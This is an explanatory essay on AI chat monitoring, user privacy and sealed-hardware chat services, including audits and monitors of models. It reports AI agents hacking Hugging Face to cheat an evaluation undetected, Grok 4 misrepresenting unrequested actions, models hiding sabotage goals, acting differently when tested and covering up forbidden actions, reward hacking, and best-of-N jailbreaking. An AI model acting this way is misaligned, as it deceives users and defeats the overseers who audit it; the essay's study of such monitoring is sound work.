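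Penney removed the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had distorted its traffic. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. For the remaining articles, the long-term trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month before the leaks to a loss of about 26,000 a month afterwards.

The effect is smaller than the 30% figure suggests. Views of the most sensitive terrorism articles fell 11 percentage points more than Wikipedia's general 15% fall, and views of the articles on security agencies fell 4 points more. When Penney corrects for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the gap between the two groups widens, with falls of 25% and 7% before subtracting the general fall.

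Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group and couldn't tell whether readers had found the same material elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

Penney's supporting survey is also weaker than he suggests. He asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is below the midpoint, though Penney takes it as a sign of avoidance.

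Other research is mixed. Penney cites a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker that found Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell 5% after the leaks, and one by Sören Preibusch in which people's new privacy habits "faded quickly". An experiment by Festic, Buchi and colleagues, which used a representative sample, gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. It found that dataveillance (the automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces) led to self-censorship. A modest chilling effect therefore looks likely, but how long it lasts is much less clear.

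Studies of chatbot users mostly rely on self-reports. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that some women feared that a chatbot would flag their conversations about abortion or that the government would subpoena them, and they often avoided the subject. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, people who discussed their mental health with ChatGPT worried about developers reading their chats, and some adapted their prompts to protect themselves.

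Many people confide in chatbots anyway. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had still discussed health topics with ChatGPT. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality can lead some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much because they wrongly assume that nobody will see it.

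Self-reports can't show how many questions people decided not to ask. OpenAI could get a better estimate by repeating Penney's study on its own traffic. It could compare traffic before and after the news in February 2026 that it had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack.

### When the system changes hands

A user who trusts an AI company today also has to guess who will control its monitoring later. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, Schneier and Cohn (2026) argue that American mass surveillance has spread far beyond its original purpose. The government justified it after the 11 September 2001 attacks as a defence against terrorism. Police now use it routinely, and the immigration agency ICE has used it against protesters. Governments get most of the information from private companies. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau buys data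 about Americans from brokers and intends to continue.

*Persistent surveillance*, Cushing's series of posts on the blog Techdirt, describes how licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock spread from homeowners' associations to police departments. Police used them to track people seeking legal abortions in other states, and a Texas sheriff claimed that one search was for a missing person when it was part of an abortion investigation. Some officers have also used such systems to follow their former wives and girlfriends, and better cameras would have made this easier.

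Surveillance can shrink again. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the indiscriminate collection. But by then the programme had been running for well over a decade, and the government had officially confirmed it only because of Edward Snowden's leaks.

An AI company's monitoring would be unusually easy to redirect. The Stasi would have had to brief thousands of informants to watch for something new, but the operator of a language model can often just rewrite a paragraph of instructions. Old records can also change hands. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat's scores for up to seven years, so they could outlast the presidential term in which they were made.

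Marlinspike was already worried about this in 2013. He used the term "oblique" surveillance for a government's collection of information that companies have accumulated for their own reasons. His example was the phone company Sprint, which answered 8 million police requests for customers' locations in 2008 and had to build an automated system to handle them. OpenAI received only 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, but Sprint's case shows that such requests can become routine.

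### Bostrom's black ball

These arguments assume that a society can survive the crimes its police fail to prevent. In his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if it couldn't. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a discovery by physicists in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

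In that world it wouldn't be enough for nearly everyone to be decent. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Among eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. The threat of prison doesn't deter them, so the police would have to stop them before they acted. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed.

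Bostrom describes a system that might do better, in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what they are doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question them or dispatch the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The system works much like the monitoring of ChatGPT, except that people could not opt out of it.

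Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He regards his hypothesis as an open question and says he has left most of the arguments against surveillance out of his article. But he warns against waiting until the danger is obvious. Within days of a new laboratory result being published, a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Society might therefore have to build one early and keep it on standby. Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and risky even if nobody intended to activate it.

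*on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. The objection would matter more if the weapon took a team to build, because those few would then have to find each other.

Bostrom's argument is harder to use in defense of what OpenAI and Anthropic do now. Their monitoring can't cover people who use open-weight models, so it falls far short of the near-perfect prevention that a black ball would require. It is more like the partial measures he also suggests, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that the public wouldn't need to own DNA synthesis machines. A company that offers its best model only through its own servers does something similar with scientific expertise.

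Bostrom and Marlinspike also disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom wants to reliably prevent acts that a very large majority strongly condemns (his definition mentions more than 99% of the population), while Marlinspike defends acts that the public later came to accept. A majority is not enough of a safeguard by itself, since most Minnesotans in the 1850s would presumably have condemned homosexuality. The scale of the harm is a better way to distinguish the cases, because people don't need to see a man-made pandemic to decide whether causing one should be legal.

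### Abortion, protest and pathogens

A woman might ask a chatbot how to get abortion pills in a state that bans them. Marlinspike's argument fits her case almost exactly, because the law is contested and women's accounts of illegal abortions helped change such laws before. Perfectly accurate monitoring would be worse for her than error-prone monitoring. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to watch her. OpenAI surely didn't have her in mind when it wrote its rule for going to the police about threats to others, but a prosecutor who considers a fetus a person could argue that the rule covers her.

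Suppose a man asks for help planning a protest. If it is a legal march, the main dangers are that he will be afraid to ask or that a later government will look for him. For protests that break the law, prevention is a bigger threat than punishment. The black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 expected the police to arrest them, and the arrests helped their cause. A system that read their plans and kept them out of the shops might have defeated them. A company looking for violent plots would also find it hard to avoid monitoring the man, because its software has to scan his plan to classify it as peaceful.

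The case is very different if someone wants help making a bird flu virus spread more easily between people. Bostrom's argument applies here if the model is good enough to make a real difference, and Marlinspike's argument barely applies. Some scientists have good reasons to ask similar questions, but they can usually identify themselves and their laboratory, and doing so is a much smaller sacrifice for them than for a woman seeking an illegal abortion.

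A company could largely confine its monitoring to the pathogen. A classifier like Anthropic's for weapons of mass destruction would have to process the other two users' messages, but the company could discard those messages and their scores immediately. To catch people who split a dangerous project into parts, it could keep and link only messages with at least a slight connection to dangerous biology. The company would miss some plots whose steps all looked harmless, but it would have no file on the abortion or the march.

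The company would also miss people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who wrote about guns. Many people would find that unacceptable, and each new shooting would bring demands to add another category.

Bostrom suggests one way to resist such pressure, which he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission for a surveillance system to operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. An AI company could let an outside body veto new categories. A legislature could still overrule that body, so deleting records would protect users more reliably than promising not to search them.

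Even then, users might not believe the monitoring was so limited. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* found that people were no more willing to accept chatbot data being shared when the stated purpose was fighting terrorism. The woman and the protester might be safe from the company's monitoring but still too worried to ask their questions.

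## Watching the models instead of the users

Constantin reports that Marlinspike's alternative is for a lab to monitor its general models with narrow ones, each trained to detect one kind of behaviour. For example, one might detect only lying, and another only attempts to switch off a security setting. A company that didn't check its users at all wouldn't have to convince them that it was only looking for pathogens.

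Cowen asked whether AI watching AI really counts, pointing to the Hugging Face breach, and Marlinspike answered that it does. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face on their own initiative while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Constantin gives no reasons for Marlinspike's answer, but the example suits him well, because no user was behind the attack and software that searched users' messages for criminals would have missed it.

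People can reasonably worry about trusting one AI to watch another. A narrow detector is easier to trust than a general model because it doesn't have to plan or pursue a goal. But it detects only what its makers thought to look for, and few people would have thought to build one for agents that break into another company to cheat on a test.

### Testing models on invented users

A lab can run many of these checks without invading anyone's privacy, because it can run them before the model has any users. Anthropic does this with Petri, a free tool it launched in October 2025. One AI model, the auditor, plays a user and simulates any tools the tested model can use, such as an email account. For example, the auditor might pretend to be a manager who wants help hiding a safety problem from inspectors. Another model, the judge, scores the tested model's behaviour.

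Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) compares models from several companies. Each model went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges scored the 362 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. Earlier models much more often gave answers that could help someone make harmful drugs or plan a terrorist attack. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out for deception. It would do something nobody had asked for, then misrepresent what it had done when the invented user questioned it.

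These scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the averages depend on how many of the scenarios encourage misbehaviour. Anthropic was grading its own model with its own tool, although two of the three judge models came from OpenAI and Google. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results will look more neutral. Petri isn't quite what Marlinspike described, because its auditors and judges are general models. Bloom, another tool that Anthropic has now integrated with Petri, is somewhat closer to his description because it tests one chosen behaviour in depth.

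An audit is harder if the model has a goal it might conceal. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

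*AuditBench* (2026) covers harder cases, using 56 models that researchers deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI investigator's success varied greatly with the training method. It exposed behaviours learned from artificial documents more easily than those learned from demonstrations. It isn't obvious which kind an accidental flaw would resemble.

The investigator did best with tools that send the model many varied prompts and look at its answers. Tools that examine the model's internal workings helped less. This helps Marlinspike's proposal, because the lab can write all the prompts itself.

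But the internal tools have improved since then. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into English. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match, on the theory that a description must contain the right information if the second copy can rebuild the numbers from it.

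Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the new tool identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had caused it. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model. This is a big improvement, but the new tool still usually failed. Models also often identify a situation as a possible test and may behave better because of it, which makes a good result before release less reassuring.

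### Checks during real conversations

Some bad behaviour therefore shows up only after release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To catch such behaviour as it happens, a company has to monitor its models while people are using them.

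The simplest way to watch a model is to have software check what it does and writes, including the notes it makes while working through a problem. Those notes are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

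Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, has built small probes that detect one behaviour, reward hacking. Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task by cheating, as when a programming agent rewrites a test so that its broken program passes. The probes are simple formulas like the one in Anthropic's weapons classifier, and Goodfire says they can run in real time at large scale. They are probably the closest thing in Anthropic's or Goodfire's published work to the narrow models Marlinspike wants.

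Anthropic's written descriptions can reveal more than a probe's score, but they take a lot of computation because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. If it wrote 300 tokens for every token of a 1,000-token answer, checking that answer would take 300,000 tokens. The descriptions can also be wrong. One described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not there. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a mistake about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic says it looks for themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

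Marlinspike's proposal would make model monitoring the main defence, and the techniques may not be ready for that. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, describes many of these techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### How a report on the model becomes a report on the user

Monitoring a model in a live conversation means processing the user's words, or numbers the model has computed from them. Whether this protects privacy depends on what the company does with the results.

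Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to tidy her clients' tax files. The agent accidentally deletes one and tells her they are all still there. A monitor checks the agent's activations, which depend on what she typed and on the files, and gives the exchange a high score for deception. At this point the company has no lasting record about her. Software has processed her text, but the agent had to do that anyway to carry out her request.

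The company could warn her and discard the score. It could also add one to a running total, so that its engineers learn that this version of the model deceives users in, say, 40 of every million conversations. Neither step requires the engineers to know who she is.

If the company stores the score under her account, it has a record about a person. That record does her little harm, since it shows only that a model lied to her. But another monitor might flag models that give out weapons instructions. If it labels an account "model explained how to make a nerve agent", the company can tell what the account's owner probably asked for. The police could demand that record just as they could demand a misuse score.

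The engineers will also want to know why the agent lied. The easiest way to find out is to open the conversation, which means reading the clients' tax files. The AI Security Institute mentions human review as one response to a worrying result. Removing the accountant's name first would help only a little, because the files are full of other names.

The engineers could instead test the agent with a made-up accountancy firm and see whether it lies again. This should work for common faults, but a fault that depends on the details of one long conversation may never reappear. In that case, the company could ask the accountant for permission to read the conversation. She would still have to trust the company not to read it without asking, unless the checks ran in sealed hardware that the company couldn't see into.

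Reading a model's activations can be more intrusive than reading the chat itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's tool, reports that the tool's descriptions of activations can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context. A description might therefore reveal a user's job even if she had deliberately never mentioned it. Anthropic has run the tool on real Claude conversations, but only those of users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

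A probe reveals much less, because it produces only a number. Narrow tools are therefore better for privacy as well as easier to trust. But a company can also use a probe to look for misuse, as Anthropic does in its weapons classifier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, built detectors from a model's individual neurons, the small units that do its calculations. These generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a detector could work on a user's message as well as on the model's reply. Watching the models and watching the users can therefore involve nearly the same software, and differ mostly in what the company looks for and keeps.

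### Four cases

The proposal does much better against some dangers than others.

| | Where the danger lies | Testing on invented users | Checking the model during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its user | The model | Can find the tendency, unless the model hides it | Can warn the user |
| A model answers a dangerous request | The answer, and often the person's purpose | Can find requests that get through | Can block the answer |
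| A person splits a harmful project into innocent questions | The person's purpose | Helps a little, within one conversation | Misses most of it without linking the person's chats |
| A user is in a suicidal crisis | The user's state of mind, and how the model responds | Can show how the model responds | Can correct a bad reply or add a helpline number |

**A model that deceives its user** is the case that best supports Marlinspike's argument. Searching the accountant's messages for signs of crime would achieve nothing, since she hasn't done anything wrong. A live monitor can alert her to the model's lie without alerting anyone else. If the alarm is false, she loses a few minutes checking her files, so even a fairly unreliable monitor could be worth having. A model that is good at hiding its motives might get past the monitor, but monitoring users wouldn't catch it either.

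A lab can test in advance whether a model answers dangerous requests by having an auditor make them. But *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes a new auditing system for AI agents, argues that existing auditors underestimate the risk of catastrophic misuse because they refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get harmful work out of the model. Its own auditors play malicious users in scenarios based on real cases. Petri's finding that the best models rarely cooperate with misuse may therefore reflect how cautious its auditors are as well as how safe the models are.

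While a model is in use, a monitor could block a recipe for a nerve agent without considering who asked, because hardly anyone has a good reason to get one from a chatbot. But both security teams and criminals ask about software flaws. If a monitor correctly reported that the model had explained a flaw, a company that hadn't vetted the customer still wouldn't know whether anything had gone wrong.

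**A person who splits up a harmful project** is the hardest case for the proposal, because each answer can be harmless and the model can be honest. A lab could have an auditor split up an attack within one conversation, then train the model to detect this. That would stop some people. But the Iranian group that built spying tools with Claude used 16 accounts, so a model with access to only one account would have had only part of the work. In the dating scam, the fraud took place outside Claude, in what the app studio told its customers.

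To work, a detector for models that unwittingly help with attacks would have to collect a person's requests over time and estimate what they were for. Even if a company called this model monitoring, the person would be under the same surveillance as with user monitoring.

**A user in a suicidal crisis** isn't misusing the model. One danger is that the model will respond badly, perhaps by agreeing that the user's family would be better off without them. A lab can test for this with invented users, including in long conversations, where a model may gradually adopt the user's view. In real conversations, the model can recognise the crisis and give a helpline number, as California requires of companion chatbots, and the company doesn't have to store anything about the user for this to work.

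A helpline number may not be enough. If the user doesn't call, a parent or an ambulance can help only if somebody knows who the user is. The company then has to monitor the user as well as the model. An adult could agree to this in advance by naming a friend for the company to contact. That would fit Marlinspike's tentative preference for consent-based surveillance, but it would leave out people who never named anyone or had nobody to name.

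### Whether a refusal is enough

Marlinspike's supporters can reply that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests doesn't need to report anybody. If Claude won't explain how to make a nerve agent, it has withheld the only help it could have given, and reporting the user adds nothing to that. A pharmacist who turns away a customer without a prescription doesn't usually call the police. Labs could use their audits to find dangerous requests that get through, train the model to refuse them, and leave the users alone.

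This is a good reply as long as the refusals work. But someone can keep rephrasing a refused request, as in best-of-N jailbreaking. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could limit the damage by storing only a count of each account's refusals. If it suspended an account for the rest of the day once it reached 20 refusals, the chance of success would fall to about 2% a day, but would still reach 45% over 30 days. These figures may be too high, because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. A permanent ban after 20 refusals would be stronger, though banned users often come back with new accounts. The count is still a small record about a person, but it reveals far less than two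 years of stored text.

A model that didn't know how to make the weapon would be safer than one that refused to explain it. Researchers have tried to produce such models with "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone might be able to get it back.

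Refusals also do little about people who don't need the model's help. The Tumbler Ridge shooter could probably have carried out her attack without ChatGPT, so she might have been just as dangerous even if it had refused to help her every time. But OpenAI could have offered information about her. Someone trying to make a new virus is more likely to depend on the model, so reliable refusals could be enough to prevent the attack. But a single failed refusal might lead to a disaster, and a company that kept no record of the earlier attempts would have no warning.

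## Chat services whose operator cannot read the conversations

Marlinspike also wants AI companies to offer chat services whose conversations they can't read. A company that does this has no text to score, store or give to the police. Marlinspike's own service, Confer, works this way, and Constantin reports that he thinks the big labs could build one too.

### One message to Confer

Suppose a woman asks Confer about a lump in her neck. Her phone encrypts her saved chats with a secret key that Confer never receives, so only her devices can open them. The phone derives the key from a passkey, a login that uses a fingerprint or face scan instead of a password.

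Before the phone sends her question, it asks the server to prove which program will read it. That program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the server whose contents the operator should be unable to read. The processor encrypts its memory, so Confer's administrators see only scrambled data. When the sealed part starts up, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters one character of the program. The processor then signs the fingerprint with a key tied to the hardware. This signed report is called a remote attestation.

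The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of Confer's software releases. Ars Technica's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did for messaging* explains that Confer signs each release and publishes it in this log. Anyone can rebuild the program from the published code and confirm that the result matches bit for bit.

If everything matches, the phone and the sealed program set up a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the question with it. Confer's ordinary servers carry the encrypted question to the sealed part, where the program decrypts it and the model generates an answer. The program encrypts the answer and sends it back. Confer can presumably tell that her account was active and roughly how much text it sent, but not that she was asking about a lump.

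The log makes it hard for the operator to treat one user differently. Without it, a company could run software that keeps conversations private for nearly everybody, and a version that lets the company read them for one journalist. Because the journalist's phone connects only to software whose fingerprint is in the log, the company would have to list the second version where other people could find it and ask what it was for.

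### How it differs from Signal

When two people talk on Signal, only their phones hold the readable text. Confer's server also has to hold the readable question, briefly and in a sealed environment, because the model can't practically compute on encrypted text. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) says that earlier projects, such as encrypted messaging and encrypted phone backups, took a massive engineering effort but were simple in one respect, because no server needed to process the data.

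Cryptographers have methods for computing on data without decrypting it. NYU DETAIL's *AI Assistants* says these methods would keep conversations as confidential as end-to-end encryption does, but require far too much computation to be practical for AI models. Chat services of this kind use sealed hardware instead.

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls the result "operator-blind processing" and describes it as the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on a server. The difference from end-to-end encryption matters most if the operator is the attacker. Someone who controls Signal's server has only scrambled messages and no key, whereas someone who controls Confer's server has a chip with the readable text inside it and has to get past the chip's defences.

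### What users still have to trust

Users can rely on attestation only if they trust the company that made the chip. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could run other software and sign a report that it was Confer's.

She also has to trust the published code. A matching fingerprint shows the server is running the program in the log, but the program could still contain mistakes or a deliberate back door. Few users can check the code themselves, so they depend on researchers to read it and on Confer to explain it. LLMBase's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike brings encryption technology to Meta AI* quotes the cryptographer JP Aumasson, who called Confer "probably the best private AI solution, all things considered". He also noted gaps in its documentation, including about which threats Confer is meant to withstand.

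She must also trust the app, because it handles her question before encrypting it and does the checking. A malicious update could skip the check or send a copy of her question somewhere else. Signal's users face the same risk. The risk is harder to guard against in a web browser, where the operator's server can send new code each time someone opens the page.

The ACLU says a service like this has to guarantee three things at once: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user can confirm this remotely. In the blog post *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg, who also wrote the ACLU's article, doubts that Meta's version can do so and argues that anyone who wants AI in their private chats should run it on their own equipment. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic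 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are also less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. But a phone can't run the largest models, so following this advice means accepting worse answers.

### How the seal can fail

The most detailed public evidence about these weaknesses comes from an audit of Private Processing, the sealed system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious, that the security firm found before launch.

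Several of the serious problems would have let an attacker get around the seal while the attestation still looked correct. For example, the system loaded some settings after it had computed the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and users' phones would not have detected it. The signed reports also contained nothing to show that they were fresh. An attacker who broke into one sealed environment once could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

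Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta built the system, not from the basic idea, but it expects other companies to repeat them. Confer is a much smaller operation than Meta, so its first version probably had similar mistakes.

Physical attacks are harder to fix with better code. An attack called TEE.fail used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips to extract secret keys, including keys used for attestation. Such an attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but the company that owns the data centre has. Trail of Bits says that AMD's technology, which Meta uses, doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and that Meta had to add controls on which processors its system would trust.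 Software running on the same machine as the sealed part can also sometimes infer secrets, for instance from how long an operation takes.

The seal protects fairly well against mass surveillance by the operator, but these weaknesses make it a less certain defence against a powerful attacker, such as a government, that wants one person's chats. To read everybody's conversations, a company would have to tamper with many machines, keep its engineers quiet and avoid leaving traces that researchers could find. However, a stolen signing key could expose many people at once.

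### What Confer's users give up

Confer can't put Claude or ChatGPT inside its sealed servers, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't share the files that make up their best models. LLMBase says most encrypted AI services rely on either open models or a privacy layer between the user and an AI company. A privacy layer can hide who is asking, but the AI company still reads the question.

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. They are probably good enough to answer questions about a lump in the neck, but the lag is a bigger drawback for a programmer who wants an agent to work unattended for a day. Marlinspike's agreement with Meta could narrow the gap by giving him access to Meta's models.

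Confer was also less convenient than its rivals at launch. According to Ars Technica, it worked directly on recent versions of macOS, iOS and Android, but Windows users had to install separate software to log in, and Linux users needed an unofficial extension. Other private chatbots, such as Lumo from the Swiss company Proton, existed in January 2026, but the biggest AI companies offered none.

### What Meta has shipped

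Meta launched Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026, two months after Marlinspike announced his agreement with the company. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) said Incognito Chat would reach users of WhatsApp and the Meta AI app over the following months.

It isn't clear how much of Incognito Chat is Marlinspike's work. Meta's launch statement says that it runs on Private Processing and doesn't mention Confer. Meta had already described Private Processing in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), almost a year before the agreement. Incognito Chat therefore supports his claim that a large company can build a private service, but it doesn't show that Meta needed Confer to build one.

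The design resembles Confer's, with an extra step to hide who is asking. The user's phone sends its encrypted request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see where the request came from but can't read it, while Meta's servers receive the request without the user's identity. Christakis and Swire note that Meta and the relay's operator could undo this protection by cooperating, a weakness the security firm NCC Group identified in an earlier review. Meta also publishes its software's fingerprints in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta runs the log with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

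WhatsApp can see that an account has used its private Meta AI chats, but not the questions or answers. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, compared the service to running "a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode" in WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who advised Meta on Private Processing, was confident that it would keep conversations private even from Meta. He has also warned that any such system becomes a very valuable target for attackers.

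At launch, Incognito Chat accepted only text and did not keep a conversation after the user left it. Cathcart said WhatsApp was working on images and voice, and might let people keep their history inside Private Processing. Web searches have to leave Private Processing, but Meta says it doesn't link them to the user, and users can turn them off.

Meta announced a second feature, Side Chat, at the same time. It lets users privately ask Meta AI about a WhatsApp conversation they are having with friends. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) reported in July that WhatsApp was testing it.

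The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* praises Incognito Chat for limiting what Meta can know, sell or hand over later. A service whose operator cannot read the conversations protects past ones well, because the company has no copies of them, but the company can still withdraw the service. In the week Incognito Chat launched, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages, saying that few people had used it.

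### Apple and Google

Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to sealed servers that don't keep it afterwards. Apple publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect, and an iPhone will send data only to a server whose software appears in a public log. Apple also designs the server chips, so users rely on Apple rather than on a separate chip maker.

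Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips inside a sealed environment. It began with features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings and suggestions drawn from a user's messages and calendar. Ordinary conversations with the Gemini chatbot remained subject to the retention and review rules described earlier. Apple and Google have shown that they can process sensitive data this way for hundreds of millions of devices or for particular features. Meta went further by sealing the chatbot conversation itself.

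### Could OpenAI and Anthropic build one?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how to run an AI model inside sealed hardware so that only the user and the model can read the conversation. It gives design principles rather than describing a product. Much of the equipment was already commercially available, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented out sealed hardware and Nvidia's H100 chip supported this kind of computing.

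Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) ran models inside a sealed H100 and found that the added delay was negligible for large enough models, such as one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The biggest models are harder because they don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 just to hold its parameters, and readable data would pass between the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded the security of those connections from their paper. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips can encrypt this traffic. Meta runs its own Muse Spark model inside Private Processing, according to Christakis and Swire, so large companies can evidently solve the problem for at least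 some of their main models.

Another reason for AI companies to buy this hardware is to protect their models. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without any safeguards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends sealed computing for models with dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that a company might want to hide such a model's parameters from its own staff.

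A company could, however, run its models in a sealed environment and still read the conversations. For example, it could protect them from Amazon while its own software inside that environment kept a log for its safety team. Marlinspike's purposes require that users be able to check what the software does with their data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat that ability as optional, and say that users without it have to trust the model's owner.

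He is therefore right that such a service is technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up more than Apple did, because they use conversations for purposes that a sealed service mostly rules out. They could no longer train on those chats unless users chose to send them. Remembering past conversations would require storage that only the user's devices or the sealed software could open. Anthropic would also have to exempt the service from its 30-day retention rule or offer only weaker models in it. It would then need another way to deal with misuse.

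### Four ways to handle misuse

A chat service whose operator cannot read the conversations can still include safety software, because software running inside the sealed system can read the text. The operator decides in advance what that software does and whether it ever reports anything to anyone outside.

| Design | What the operator learns | What gets through | Patterns across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
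| No check | Nothing about the content | Any misuse the model is able to help with | Not visible |
| A model trained to refuse | Nothing about the content | New jailbreaks, and projects split into harmless-looking parts | Not visible |
| A sealed classifier that blocks but reports nothing | Nothing, or anonymous totals | Ambiguous requests and most split projects | Visible only to sealed software that keeps records |
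| A sealed classifier that reports above a threshold | Who crossed it, and perhaps what they wrote | Anything the classifier misses or scores too low | Visible to sealed software that keeps records, and reportable |

**With no check**, a sealed service is much like an open-weight model that the user runs at home, except that misuse is a little easier because the user needs no equipment. If the service runs an ordinary open-weight model, it doesn't let a determined criminal do anything new. It would be much riskier for a company to offer its strongest model this way, since nobody can get that model elsewhere.

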